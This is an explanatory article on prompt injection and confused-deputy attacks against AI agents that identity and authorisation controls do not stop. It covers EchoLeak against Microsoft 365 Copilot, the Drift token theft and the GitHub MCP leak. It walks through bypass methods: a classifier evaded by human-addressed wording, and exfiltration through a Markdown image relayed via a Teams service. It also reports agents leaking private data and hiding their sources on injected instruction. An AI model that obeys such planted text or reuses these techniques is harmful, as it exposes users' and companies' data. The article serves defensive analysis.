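# Attacks on running AI agents that identity and authorisation controls do not stop

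## What identity and authorisation check when an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools, read the results and continue towards a goal. Organisations give agents access to email, customer databases and source code. They control that access with the same kind of identity layer they use for employees and other programs. This layer authenticates whoever makes a request, issues credentials and decides which requests to allow. Some attacks on agents defeat the identity layer, often by stealing a credential. In others, the layer works as designed, but the attacker changes something the agent reads, remembers or runs, and the agent then misuses access that it rightly holds.

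A sound identity layer lets such an attack through because of what it checks and where in the agent's operation it checks.

### One turn of the loop

The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of each tool. A tool description can be short. Quarkslab, a security firm, built a small medical assistant whose only tool is described by a name, a sentence of explanation and one input, a patient's ID number. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns text. This may be an answer for the user or a proposed tool call, which gives a tool's name and values for its inputs. The proposal changes nothing in the outside world until the harness runs the function. The harness then adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating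 this cycle until the model returns an answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), notes that an agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times within one task.

Outside material can enter this loop in several places. A tool may return a web page, an email or a database row that a stranger wrote. Many agents also have a memory, in which the harness stores information from one step or session and puts it back into a later prompt, often with no record of where that information came from. Tools run in an execution environment with files, installed programs, network connections and often credentials. Someone who can alter a configuration file there may be able to change what the harness does before the model receives any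 prompt. Tools may also come from programs separate from the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common protocol that agents use to discover and call tools offered by such programs, which are known as MCP servers.

### Tokens, scopes and delegation

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorisation determines whether that requester may perform the requested action on the resource. For agents, authorisation often runs through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives an access token, a string of characters it attaches to its requests. Each token has a scope, the set of actions and resources it covers.

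The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how an agent's client software gets access to an MCP server. The client first sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and directs the client to the authorisation server that issues tokens for the MCP server. Ideally, the rejection also states the scope that the request needs, such as permission to read files. The client opens a browser window in which the user approves the access, and the authorisation server returns a code that the client exchanges for a token. Every later request carries the token, and the MCP server must check that the token was meant for it and not for another service. If the agent later tries something outside the scope, such as writing a file, the server rejects the request and lists the scope required, and the client can then request a token with a wider scope.

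All of this is optional in MCP. Servers that communicate with the client through standard input and output, as programs on the user's own machine commonly do, should not use it; they take their credentials from the environment instead.

OAuth tokens are commonly bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. In the NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo recommend tightly scoped tokens that only one service will accept and whose lifetimes match those of short-lived agents. They also point to sender-constrained tokens, which a thief cannot use without proving possession of a cryptographic key.

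An agent usually acts for someone, so the identity layer should represent both the agent and the user. One shortcut is for the user to give the agent a password, an API key or a session cookie, which represents only the user. OpenID Foundation (2026), in a reply to NIST, reported seeing this across industries and said that it leaves people unable to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's in any audit log. Delegation instead gives the agent its own identity and a token recording that it acts on behalf of a particular user, with some of that user's rights. A survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes direct grants of specific permissions, proxy arrangements through an intermediary service or token, and temporary grants that expire automatically. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) had earlier proposed building delegation on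 OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the layer above OAuth that authenticates the user.

Another check inside a company is which running program is presenting the token. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) issues cryptographic identities to workloads (running programs), so that a service can verify that its caller is the support agent's process and not another process on the network. A SPIFFE identity covers the process but not the text the process has taken in.

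### The access decision

All these credentials feed one decision. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, a standard that became final in January 2026, define a format in which the program guarding a resource can ask a separate policy service whether to let a request through. The query must contain a subject (the requester), an action and a resource, and it may contain a context. The answer is true or false. As a function:

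*decision*(requester, action, resource, context) → allow or deny

In one of the standard's examples, the requester is alice@example.com, the action is reading, the resource is account 123, and the context is a time. Gazitt and colleagues suggest that the context could also include other information, such as where the request came from and the capabilities of the guarding program.

An authorisation policy considers the requester, the action, the resource and the context, but not the reason for the request. This hardly matters for most software, because developers can review the code that determines a program's requests before they deploy it. An agent's next call, however, depends on the text in its prompt, some of which may come from a stranger. Suppose an agent sends the same file to the same outside address twice, on Monday because the user asked for it and on Tuesday because a web page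 it had opened contained an instruction to do so. The requester, action and resource are the same, and the context may also be the same in every respect that the policy considers. If it is, the policy must either permit both requests or refuse both. Stronger authentication does not help, because the requester was correctly identified both times.

Strictly, the origin of the request is absent by custom and not by necessity. The context is an open field, and a harness could write into it that the agent had just read an untrusted page. But somebody would first have to keep that record, and keep it accurately while the model works text from many sources into one proposal. Gazitt and colleagues note that many authorisation systems are stateless and expect the guarding program to pass in every attribute that the policy needs. An email server that receives a well-formed request from an agent ordinarily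 has no such attribute to pass. (Information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity, is an attempt to supply it.)

### Hardy's compiler

This problem predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a file in SYSX, so staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The billing file was in SYSX too. A user learned its name and told the compiler to write the debugging output there. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

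Hardy considered having the compiler refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Refusing only the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to extend the list whenever a new one appeared. He concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence, and could not specify which one a given write relied on. The first fix was a new system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. Under that scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

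A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led into using it for someone who lacks it. Agents fit this definition well enough, but Hardy's solution is harder to apply to them. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could attach the right authority to each. In an agent, the same model produces both kinds of action from the same prompt, and no line of code separates the user's wishes from a stranger's text.

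### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the usual way to turn a language-model agent into a confused deputy. In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the agent types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. According to the Stack Overflow opinion piece *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, the underlying weakness is that agents cannot reliably separate instructions from data. The user's message, a retrieved document and the body of an email all end up in one prompt.

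Quarkslab tried several attacks on its medical assistant. Logged in as patient 1, the testers asked for another patient's history and got it. They then added a line to the system prompt that confined the assistant to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. Next they gave the assistant a web page disguised as a diabetes study, with a hidden comment requesting patient 2's full history, and the assistant disclosed the records. A few lines of code in the tool itself stopped the attack by comparing the requested patient number with the one in the login session. Quarkslab concluded that the confused deputy is an authorisation issue, not an AI issue.

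The conclusion is right for that assistant. Patient 1 had no right to patient 2's records, and the tool never checked. Stack Overflow reports a much larger case of the same kind, in which attackers took over more than twenty thousand Instagram accounts. They asked Meta's AI support assistant to attach their own email addresses to accounts they did not own, then requested password resets. Another part of Meta's system should have verified that each address belonged to the account, but that check never ran. Adding the missing check fixes both cases, but it does not help when the check already runs and returns the correct answer.

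### The support agent

For example, a company's support agent might be allowed to read tickets, read customer records and send email. A staff member asks it to handle forty tickets that came in overnight. The agent has its own identity and a token that expires within the hour and identifies the staff member it is acting for. The token covers only those forty tickets, the records of the forty customers who wrote them, and email to those customers' addresses. One of the customers is an attacker, whose ticket contains an ordinary complaint followed by a paragraph written like an internal procedure. The paragraph asks the agent to include another customer's details in its reply, and the agent does so.

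| Tool call | Decision | Why the decision is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Read the attacker's ticket | Allow | The ticket is in the queue, and reading what strangers write is the job |
| Read the record of another customer in the queue | Allow | She wrote in too, and the agent needs her record to answer her |
| Send an email to the attacker | Allow | He is a customer with an open ticket, which calls for a reply |

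The email contains the other customer's home address and order history. Every token was valid, every request was within scope, and the log correctly shows which agent acted and for whom. The problem is that a sentence in the ticket caused the agent to copy data from the record into the email. None of the decisions in the table used this connection between the calls as an input.

The company could have given the agent a narrower task. If the agent handled each ticket in a separate run, with a token for only that customer's record, the attacker could use their ticket to obtain only their own details. This is a good design where the work allows it, but the agent could no longer notice that five of the forty complaints have the same cause. Some jobs also cannot be divided this way. An assistant that answers questions across a person's whole mailbox needs access to all of it, including messages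 from strangers.

### A theft that identity controls do address

The August 2025 attack on Drift used stolen credentials, not a prompt. Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, and many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. Salesloft published the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, in its *Trust Center*. Between March and June, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded material from its code repositories. The attacker then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud (AWS) and obtained the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

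*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August the attacker used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce instances, count the records, export large volumes of data and search that data for further secrets such as AWS keys and passwords. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of the Drift application's active tokens.

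Drift's language model plays no part in any of these accounts. Salesforce received tokens that identified Drift, but somebody else was sending them. Identity controls are meant to prevent this, and several could have helped. Salesloft told its integration partners that all genuine Drift traffic should come from a known set of network addresses, whereas many of the malicious addresses were exit nodes of Tor, an anonymising network. Location is one of the context fields in the access decision, so a policy that used it could have refused those requests. Sender-constrained tokens would have been useless without the matching key, although an intruder inside Drift's cloud environment might have found the key as well. Short-lived access tokens alone would have helped less than one might expect, because the stolen tokens included refresh tokens, which a client uses to get new access tokens.

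SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) emphasises that the tokens were stored on Salesloft's side of the integration. Every customer that enabled Drift had therefore extended its trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, though most customers probably did not think of it that way.

### The ideal-credentials test

The support agent and Drift cases suggest a test for every case: would the attack still work if every credential were valid, unshared, short-lived and scoped to the task? This ideal-credentials test was devised for this reference and is not an established measure. An attack *still works* if the attacker would get the same result with ideal credentials in place. It *works in part* if the method would still work but reach less, or if ideal credentials would block one of several stages. It *fails* if it depended on a stolen, shared, stale or overbroad credential.

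The Drift theft fails because the test assumes that two parties never hold the same token, as they do when a token is stolen. The support agent's leak still works if the task is the whole night's queue, but it fails if each ticket is a separate task with its own token. "The task" has no natural size, and a verdict can depend on how finely the work is divided, so each verdict needs its assumed task stated alongside it.

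The answers are also judgements about what would have happened, because nobody reran the incidents with better tokens. The test deliberately assumes ideal credentials, whereas many real deployments share passwords or leave out MCP's optional authorisation. Better credentials alone would not stop an attack that still succeeds under these assumptions, but an attack that fails under them could still work against an organisation with weaker credentials.

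### What NIST proposed to cover

How far identity controls can protect agents is disputed, and NIST treats prompt injection as a separate matter in its own plans. A concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026 by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside enterprises. The NCCoE builds worked examples of security practice from commercial products. The project's areas of interest were identifying agents as distinct from humans, authorising them, linking them to the users who delegate to them, logging what they do, and tracking the data that flows through them. It would leave agents from untrusted outside sources to a later phase and exclude systems that only retrieve documents for a model or rely only on the model's training data.

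Booth and colleagues put their questions to reviewers about prompt injection under a separate heading from those on identification, authentication, authorisation and auditing. They asked which controls help prevent direct and indirect injection, and which can limit the damage afterwards. Under authorisation, they also asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, which is close to asking for the input that the access decision lacks. The work on data flows would come closer to providing that input. It would track the provenance of user prompts and input data, meaning where they came from, to support policy decisions about what an agent may do. The paper's candidate standards include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, along with one for managing accounts and one for access policies, but Booth and colleagues describe none of them as a way to track provenance.

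The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, replaces the paper's "AI"), now has a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. In NIST's blog post, which draws on the same comments, Fisher and Galluzzo warn against shared credentials, long-lived tokens, broad access, agents that run under a local user's account, and over-reliance on human approval. They do not discuss prompt injection, but they concede that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may still exploit vulnerabilities or find orphaned credentials and use them to escalate its privileges.

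## EchoLeak: data taken from Microsoft 365 Copilot by an email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the emails, files and chats that the employee can open, adds relevant passages to a language model's prompt, and shows the answer. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a security firm, found that an outsider could get internal data out of Copilot by sending an employee one email. They called the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which finished fixing its servers in May. The flaw became public on 11 June 2025 under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711.

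*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. "Zero-click" means the victim does not have to click on anything. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) later analysed the attack stage by stage from public material, without reproducing it. Microsoft's advisory is only a few lines long.

### How the email entered the prompt

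Only employees could use Copilot, so the attacker could not query it directly. But anyone could email an employee, and Copilot searched the employee's mailbox along with OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, so the search might return a stranger's email.

The attacker still needed Copilot's search to retrieve that email. Systems like Copilot commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so Aim wrote a long one with sections on many everyday office subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated its instructions in each. Aim did not know how Copilot's search worked internally, but according to Ravia, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no figure for how often this worked.

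The attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but in the two technical accounts the email enters the prompt only when a question causes Copilot to retrieve it. This difference matters little to anyone who uses Copilot at work.

Microsoft had a classifier for what it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), which was supposed to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim got past it by writing the email as if to its human recipient, with no mention of AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible, and adds that good collections of real injections for training a classifier are scarce. A more basic difficulty is that ordinary business email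 is full of instructions. A request to compile some figures is harmless when a colleague reads it but becomes an attack when a program with access to the figures treats it as a command.

### How Copilot chose what to leak

In the email, the attacker told the reader to take the most sensitive information in the surrounding context. The attacker did not need to know what the company kept or where, because the model selected the information. According to Ravia, it could select from the whole chat history, anything Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation.

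The ordinary permission system worked at this stage, since Copilot retrieved only what the employee could open. Aim calls the result an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent, although no token exceeded its OAuth scope. Ravia compares the email to an unprivileged program that uses a privileged one to reach protected files, which makes Copilot a confused deputy.

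### How the answer carried the data out

Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so the attack used Copilot's answer to get the data out. The injected instructions made Copilot include in its answer a web address that pointed to the attacker's server and contained the stolen text. Any program that requested this address would send the text to the server's log.

Three controls stood in the way:

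- **Link removal.** Microsoft stripped external links from Copilot's answers. Copilot wrote its answers in Markdown, a simple formatting notation, and Markdown has more than one way of writing a link. The filter recognised the usual form but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. At this stage the attack still needed the user to click the link.
- **The image allowlist.** Aim replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads without a click. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server was not on it. However, the list included Microsoft's own services, and one Teams service would fetch content from any address that it received. The browser sent its request to Teams, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker.
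- **Source references.** Copilot can name the documents behind an answer, which might have led the employee to the strange email. The email told its recipient never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot obeyed.

Aim had first found a similar relay through SharePoint, but that one worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

### The repair, and whether anyone was affected

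Microsoft's advisory did not list the changes it made. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the advisory, describes the flaw as fully mitigated, with no action needed from users. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the variant links and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options that keep Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. The first change addresses how data left and the second how the attacker's instructions reached Copilot, but neither would make the classifier better at recognising an instruction phrased for a human reader.

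Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. He said five months was at the very high end for fixing a flaw of this kind, and that it took so long partly because the flaw was so new to the Microsoft teams involved.

No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft told Fortune that it had dealt with the issue before it affected customers, and the advisory marks the flaw as not exploited. The vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after disclosure. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, but he had no evidence that anyone had targeted them. None of these statements explains how Microsoft checked. A victim would have had little to report, since the only visible trace might have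 been an image that failed to load.

EchoLeak was elaborate, but its basic pattern was familiar. Willison (2025), in a blog post commenting on Ravia's and sharing its title, called it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. All of them combined private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Similar flaws in Copilot followed. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another command injection from October 2025, with no known exploitation. Microsoft gave it the same severity score as EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers another flaw from 2026.

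### The ideal-credentials test

Suppose Copilot's task is to answer an employee's questions from that employee's mailbox, files and chats. EchoLeak would still work if Copilot had its own identity and a read-only token that expired after each answer and covered exactly what the employee may read. As heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes, Copilot gave each employee access only to their own data, but that data could itself be sensitive. Removing the ability to send messages would not have helped either, because Copilot never had it. The employee's browser sent the data by loading an image.

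A stricter version would issue a separate token for each question and limit it to the documents relevant to that question. This would have limited benefit because the search had already narrowed the prompt to a few relevant passages plus the conversation, and the attacker asked for the most sensitive information among them. The token would block any irrelevant documents the search had returned, but the same method would still work on the rest.

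Reddy and Gujral recommend that Copilot exclude external email by default from answers about internal projects, which they describe as least privilege. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but the rule depends on who wrote each passage, and the employee's token gives access to both the stranger's email and the project file. Designs that record where text came from do not have to detect injections, whereas Microsoft's classifier did, as do most of the defences that developers have built into models and the software around them.

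### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

A better classifier might have caught Aim's email. It is harder to say whether it would also have caught an email written by someone who had studied the new classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who had studied them. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Researchers commonly get such rates by replaying a fixed list of known attacks, or by running a generic attack program with a small budget.

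Nasr and colleagues instead tested each defence with a loop. An attacker proposes a text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write a better text. They built three automated versions of the loop. One used the model's gradients, one used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and one had a language model repeatedly alter the best candidates. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

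The defences against injection failed in similar ways, though they rest on quite different ideas:

| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the text to trust, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% success, against as little as 1% for a fixed list of attacks |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of injection so that it learns to ignore them | 96% success against Meta SecAlign, against 2% for a fixed list |
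| Separate detectors | A classifier screens text, as Microsoft's did | Over 90% success against three detectors, 71% against the fourth |
| Hidden checks | Runs the model a second time on a harmless task and looks for the same tool calls | 76% success against MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Many texts that got past the detectors looked like routine office procedure. One claimed that company policy required deleting a tracking file whenever anyone moved a calendar entry. Nasr and colleagues say a detector could not flag texts like this without also raising many more false alarms. Aim's email was hard to detect for the same reason.

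These percentages describe attacks that the researchers had already tuned, so they are not the chance that a single email gets through. The tests also differed between defences, so the percentages cannot be used to rank them. When the automated attacker targeted a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after each try, whereas an outsider who emails a company usually gets no feedback.

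The human results are harder to dismiss, because participants succeeded against every defence Nasr and colleagues tested them on, despite having only limited information and feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time. A near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks therefore seems to be poor evidence about an attacker who is willing to keep trying. The results do not show that every such attacker will get through to a particular company at an affordable cost, and the experiments did not aim to measure that cost.

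### Injection rates for newer models

The models have improved since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition run by Gray Swan, a security firm, with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and hid this in its final reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

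Participants could see the conversation their text would enter and knew the exact action they had to cause, whereas Aim could not see a victim's Copilot session. But the participants had to succeed within a single turn.

All 13 models were from the 2025 generation. The competition has continued, with rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week public bug bounty for injections against production agents, meaning the model plus the harness that customers use.

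Some of the most detailed figures for 2026 models come from a developer, Anthropic, in the document it published with Claude Opus 5 in July. Schneier (2026) quotes them in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Prompt injection attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8; 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer; and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

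TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed this test with Gray Swan and the two government institutes, and that it covers 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost stopped failing. However, a collection of existing attacks is close to the kind of fixed list that Nasr and colleagues criticise. The rates are good evidence that Opus 5 resists those attacks better than its rivals do, but weaker evidence of how well it resists attacks written specially for it.

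Anthropic also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports this alongside OpenAI's admission, the previous December, that injection may never be fully solved. The result is strong, but if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

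Success rates are higher in other tests. On LivePI, a benchmark from May 2026, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists success rates of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but doesn't state how many attempts the attacker had. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's tests never succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model operated a graphical interface. A success rate therefore means little without the test, the setting and the number of attempts.

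### What repeated attempts do

The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a filter stops 99% of attempts, *p* is 0.01, and the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. On these assumptions, an attacker who sends 100 emails, which takes little effort, is more likely than not to get at least one through.

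Real attempts are not independent, and published figures show how far off the formula is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts in a Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | More attempts, measured | More attempts, if independent |
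|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

(That Opus 4.5 also reaches 63% after 100 attempts is a coincidence. Its rate for a single attempt was almost five times the 1% in the example.)

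In every row the formula predicts more successes than the testers found, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Attacks on easy scenarios succeed within a few attempts, so most further attempts are on hard ones, where they achieve little and may never succeed. Wordings also differ in how likely they are to work. If a filter always blocks 99 wordings out of 100 and always passes the remaining one, sending a blocked wording a hundred times achieves nothing, but an attacker who has found the one that passes can send it to a hundred employees and get through every time.

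The formula does not describe the second attacker, who is the more worrying one. Once Aim had an email that passed Microsoft's classifier, it had no obvious reason to expect the classifier to do better in the next company's mailbox. Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises *p* over time. This effect did not show in the totals from the Gray Swan competition, where Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model grew roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. But participants could switch between models and scenarios, so the totals could easily miss one person's improvement at a single task. Several attack strategies did carry over between model families and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

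### The case for keeping filters

Filters can still help. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited part of a defence because they are easy to deploy and stop some careless or opportunistic attacks. Gruss says Aim needed three months to reverse-engineer Copilot, and most attackers are not research teams with that much time.

Anthropic's tests also found that added safeguards made attacks less successful but did not stop them all. When an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each browser environment, improved safeguards cut the share of successful attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. In the test of Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which few companies would accept for an agent with access to their payroll.

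Filters can also alert defenders to an attack. Microsoft connects its injection filter, Prompt Shields, to its security-monitoring product, Defender for Cloud, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. If an attacker needs forty failed emails to find one that works, the company may notice some of the forty, block the sender and look for similar messages. Each failure can therefore make the next attempt harder, so assuming that attempts are independent can overstate the attacker's chances.

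However, it works only if the company can see the attacker's failed attempts. An attacker can subscribe to the same assistant, practise on their own account and send the victim nothing until a wording works. The classifier would then raise no alarm, because the victim receives only an email that the classifier already let through in those tests. An alert would have to come from somewhere else, such as a monitor that detects an image request with a long string of company data in its address.

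## Tool servers: the GitHub and WhatsApp demonstrations

Copilot had no tool for sending data, so Aim had to get the data out through an image in the answer. An agent connected to MCP servers often has several tools that can send or publish data. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) and *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), both from the Zurich security company Invariant Labs, show how an attacker can use such tools to leak the user's data. In the GitHub attack, the attacker's text was in an issue that a tool returned. In the WhatsApp attack, it was in a tool's description, which the model receives before it calls any tool. A token with narrower permissions stops the GitHub attack in many everyday uses but helps much less against the WhatsApp attack.

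### A public issue and private repositories

GitHub keeps software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can normally file an issue, typically a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's own MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and submit changes. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server works on the user's account, so the agent can also reach anything private there.

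The researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up an account with a public Pacman game and several private repositories. They connected it to Claude Desktop, running the Claude 4 Opus model, and planted an issue on the game. In the issue, they complained that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked the reader to go through the README files (the introductory pages) of all the author's repositories and write about the author. Willison quotes part of the text in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

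The user then asked Claude to look at the game's open issues, and the attack ran in four steps:

1. The agent listed the issues on the public repository, as the user had asked, and went through them until it reached the planted one.
2. It read material from the user's private repositories.
3. It wrote what it had found into a change to the Pacman project.
4. It submitted the change as a pull request, a proposal to merge new material, on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

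The pull request disclosed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The token belonged to the user, who was entitled to make every one of these requests, so GitHub had no reason to refuse them. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, because the server's code had no flaw.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking would avoid the attack, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow". The researchers gave no success rate. Newer models would probably resist this attack more often, but the permissions that made the leak possible do not depend on the model.

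### What a token for one repository would have prevented

One commenter in the Hacker News thread *GitHub MCP exploited* argued that this was hardly an attack, because anyone who gives a model a credential should expect it to do whatever that credential allows. The commenter added that GitHub offers fine-grained tokens that cover a single repository.

That objection is correct for the request in the demonstration. The task was to look at the open issues on the Pacman game, so a token scoped to that task would have covered only that repository. GitHub would have refused the second step, and the agent would have had nothing private to publish. The attack fails the ideal-credentials test because it depended on an overbroad token. EchoLeak did not depend on one, since Copilot needed the whole mailbox to do its job.

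The task did not require write access either. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, which would have blocked the pull request even if the agent had already read the private files. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers said that about 17% of users use the read-only mode.

If the agent's token is limited to the one repository but can write to it, the attacker could still influence what the agent does there. A planted issue might lead the agent to close other people's bug reports or propose a harmful change, but neither would expose the user's salary.

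Invariant Labs considered token permissions too rigid and proposed enforcing the limit while the agent runs. Its example policy compares the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls and stops the agent when they differ. This confines the session to whichever repository the agent accesses first, so the user does not have to choose one in advance. The policy covers only the tools it lists, so someone has to add any new tool that can read a repository.

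Both versions hinder work that spans repositories. Suppose a company publishes an open-source library and also uses it in a private product. A stranger files an issue reporting a crash in the library. To find out whether the product is affected, the agent must read the issue and the private code in the same session. If it must also reply to the stranger, it needs write access to the public repository. A token with the permissions this task requires also allows every step of the attack, so the attack still works.

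The company could stop the agent from replying publicly by issuing one credential that only reads the library and another that reads and writes the product's code. The agent could then not publish private code through GitHub, but a person would have to answer the stranger. The stranger's text could still affect what the agent writes into the product, so someone should review those changes before merging them. This split makes sense where a leak would be worse than a bad proposed change, but it has to be set up for each kind of task.

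### How a tool description reaches the model

In the GitHub case the agent had to fetch the attacker's text, but a tool description arrives without the agent fetching it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes how the agent's client software asks each server for a list of its tools and receives a name, a description and a schema (a formal statement of the inputs) for each one. The model needs these to know what a tool does and what values to supply.

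The harness normally puts the tool descriptions from every connected server into one prompt. A description written by one server's operator therefore appears alongside those of other servers' tools, even if the model never calls the tool it describes.

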